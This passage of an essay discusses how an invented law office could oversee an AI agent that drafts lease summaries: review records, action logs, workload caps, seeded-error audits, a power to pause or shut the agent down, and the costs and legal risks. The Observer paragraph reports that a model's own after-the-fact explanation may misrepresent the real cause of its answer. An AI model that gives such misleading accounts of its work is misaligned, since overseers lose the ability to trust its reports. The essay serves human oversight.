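A useful record lets someone else repeat the check. Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026), a guide for architects, recommends recording what the machine contributed, who checked it, what test and source they used, and the result. It illustrates the need with an AI-written code study that cites a fire-safety provision missing from the edition of the building code in force. The architect seals the drawings without anyone tracing the citation, because no one had been assigned to do it.

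For the lease with the amended deadline, a record might read:

> The agent (version 3.2) gave the renewal deadline as 30 June, citing clause 14 of the lease. The reviewing lawyer checked this against the lease and amendment 1, which changes the date to 31 March, and corrected the deadline on 4 May. The diary entry was corrected before release.

This takes a minute to write, and a colleague can learn far more from it than from "reviewed and approved". The lawyer shouldn't have to write as much about every clause, because the record would then take longer than the review. She could write this much about deadlines, rent and the tenant's options, and let the filing system automatically record which documents she opened.

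The office should keep the agent's action log with these records. According to an opinion article in the Observer, a model's own explanation of its answer can't replace the log, because the explanation is produced afterwards and may misrepresent the real cause. The article also says that when several companies' agents work in sequence, each may log its own actions but not what it passed to the next. The invented office would have that problem if one vendor's agent wrote the summaries and another's managed the diary.

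### Workload caps and the power to suspend

Records can't make up for a lack of time, so the office can cap the reviewer's workload by dividing her available hours by the time a proper review takes. If that allows 400 summaries a month, as in the earlier example, the other 600 have to go to colleagues or wait, and the agent should stop adding to her queue once it is full. The office can then seed errors to test whether the cap is low enough. If she catches 80% of them in the morning but only 50% after her fifteenth file of the day, the office should give her fewer files, even if she says she can manage.

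Someone must also be able to stop the agent. The Observer article recommends naming a person for each system who has the authority to change it or shut it down. Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed the letter asking for Doctronic's suspension, but the board can only advise the state. Officials refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a reasonable answer during the first phase, but it would be much weaker once physicians reviewed only a sample. The state's AI office and Doctronic can each end the agreement at any time, but a pharmacist who spots a problem can only refer that renewal to a physician.

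In the invented office, any reviewer should be able to pause the agent at once, without asking a partner whose income depends on the number of summaries. A named partner could then decide when to restart it. The office should write down in advance what triggers a pause, such as an email to the wrong client, an unannounced update or a detection rate below 60% over 60 seeded errors. It also needs a plan for the work that would pile up, or it will be tempted to leave a faulty agent running. Lawyers would need 750 hours to write 1,000 summaries by hand at 45 minutes each, so they would have to start with the leases whose deadlines are closest.

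### Cost and legal risk

Firms may object that checking the reviewers uses up the time the agent saved. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gave American Banker the example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. A firm in that position would do better to return to doing the work by hand.

The invented office is in a better position. If a summary takes 45 minutes by hand and 15 minutes to review properly, the agent saves 500 hours a month. Seeding 20 errors and re-checking 50 files takes about 19 of those hours, or 4%, and costs about $3,800 at $200 an hour. If the results lead the office to catch one more error a month, its clients save $5,000. But the office saves only $1,000 per error, so it would need to catch four more errors a month to cover the cost of the tests. A firm may therefore neglect worthwhile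 audits, which is a reason for regulators or insurers to ask for them.

The objection is stronger for a sole practitioner with 50 leases a month. At four seeded errors a month, she would need 15 months to accumulate 60, and she has nobody to plant them. She could exchange practice files with another small firm, with the clients' details removed. Or she could give the agent only work that she can check completely.

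The other worry is that the results will help someone sue. A tenant's lawyer would want a report showing that the office misses a quarter of the errors. Whether the lawyer could obtain it depends on the jurisdiction and on how the office ran the audit, so the office should get legal advice before it starts. Deleting unfavorable results after a claim arrives could harm the office far more than the results themselves.

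But having no records is also risky. The Legal 500 guide notes that a firm without them has to reconstruct its decisions from memory, and the gap can become an issue in the dispute, although a missing record doesn't prove that no review took place. Insurers may also ask how a firm checks machine-assisted work. The guide adds that following its method gives no protection from liability.

A detection rate of 75% is easier to defend if the office can show that it responded by lowering the reviewer's workload and adding a check for unopened amendments. It is very hard to defend if the office saw the figure in March and had still changed nothing when a tenant lost his premises in September. A firm that isn't prepared to act on the results has good reason to fear an audit, but skipping the audit wouldn't make its clients any safer.
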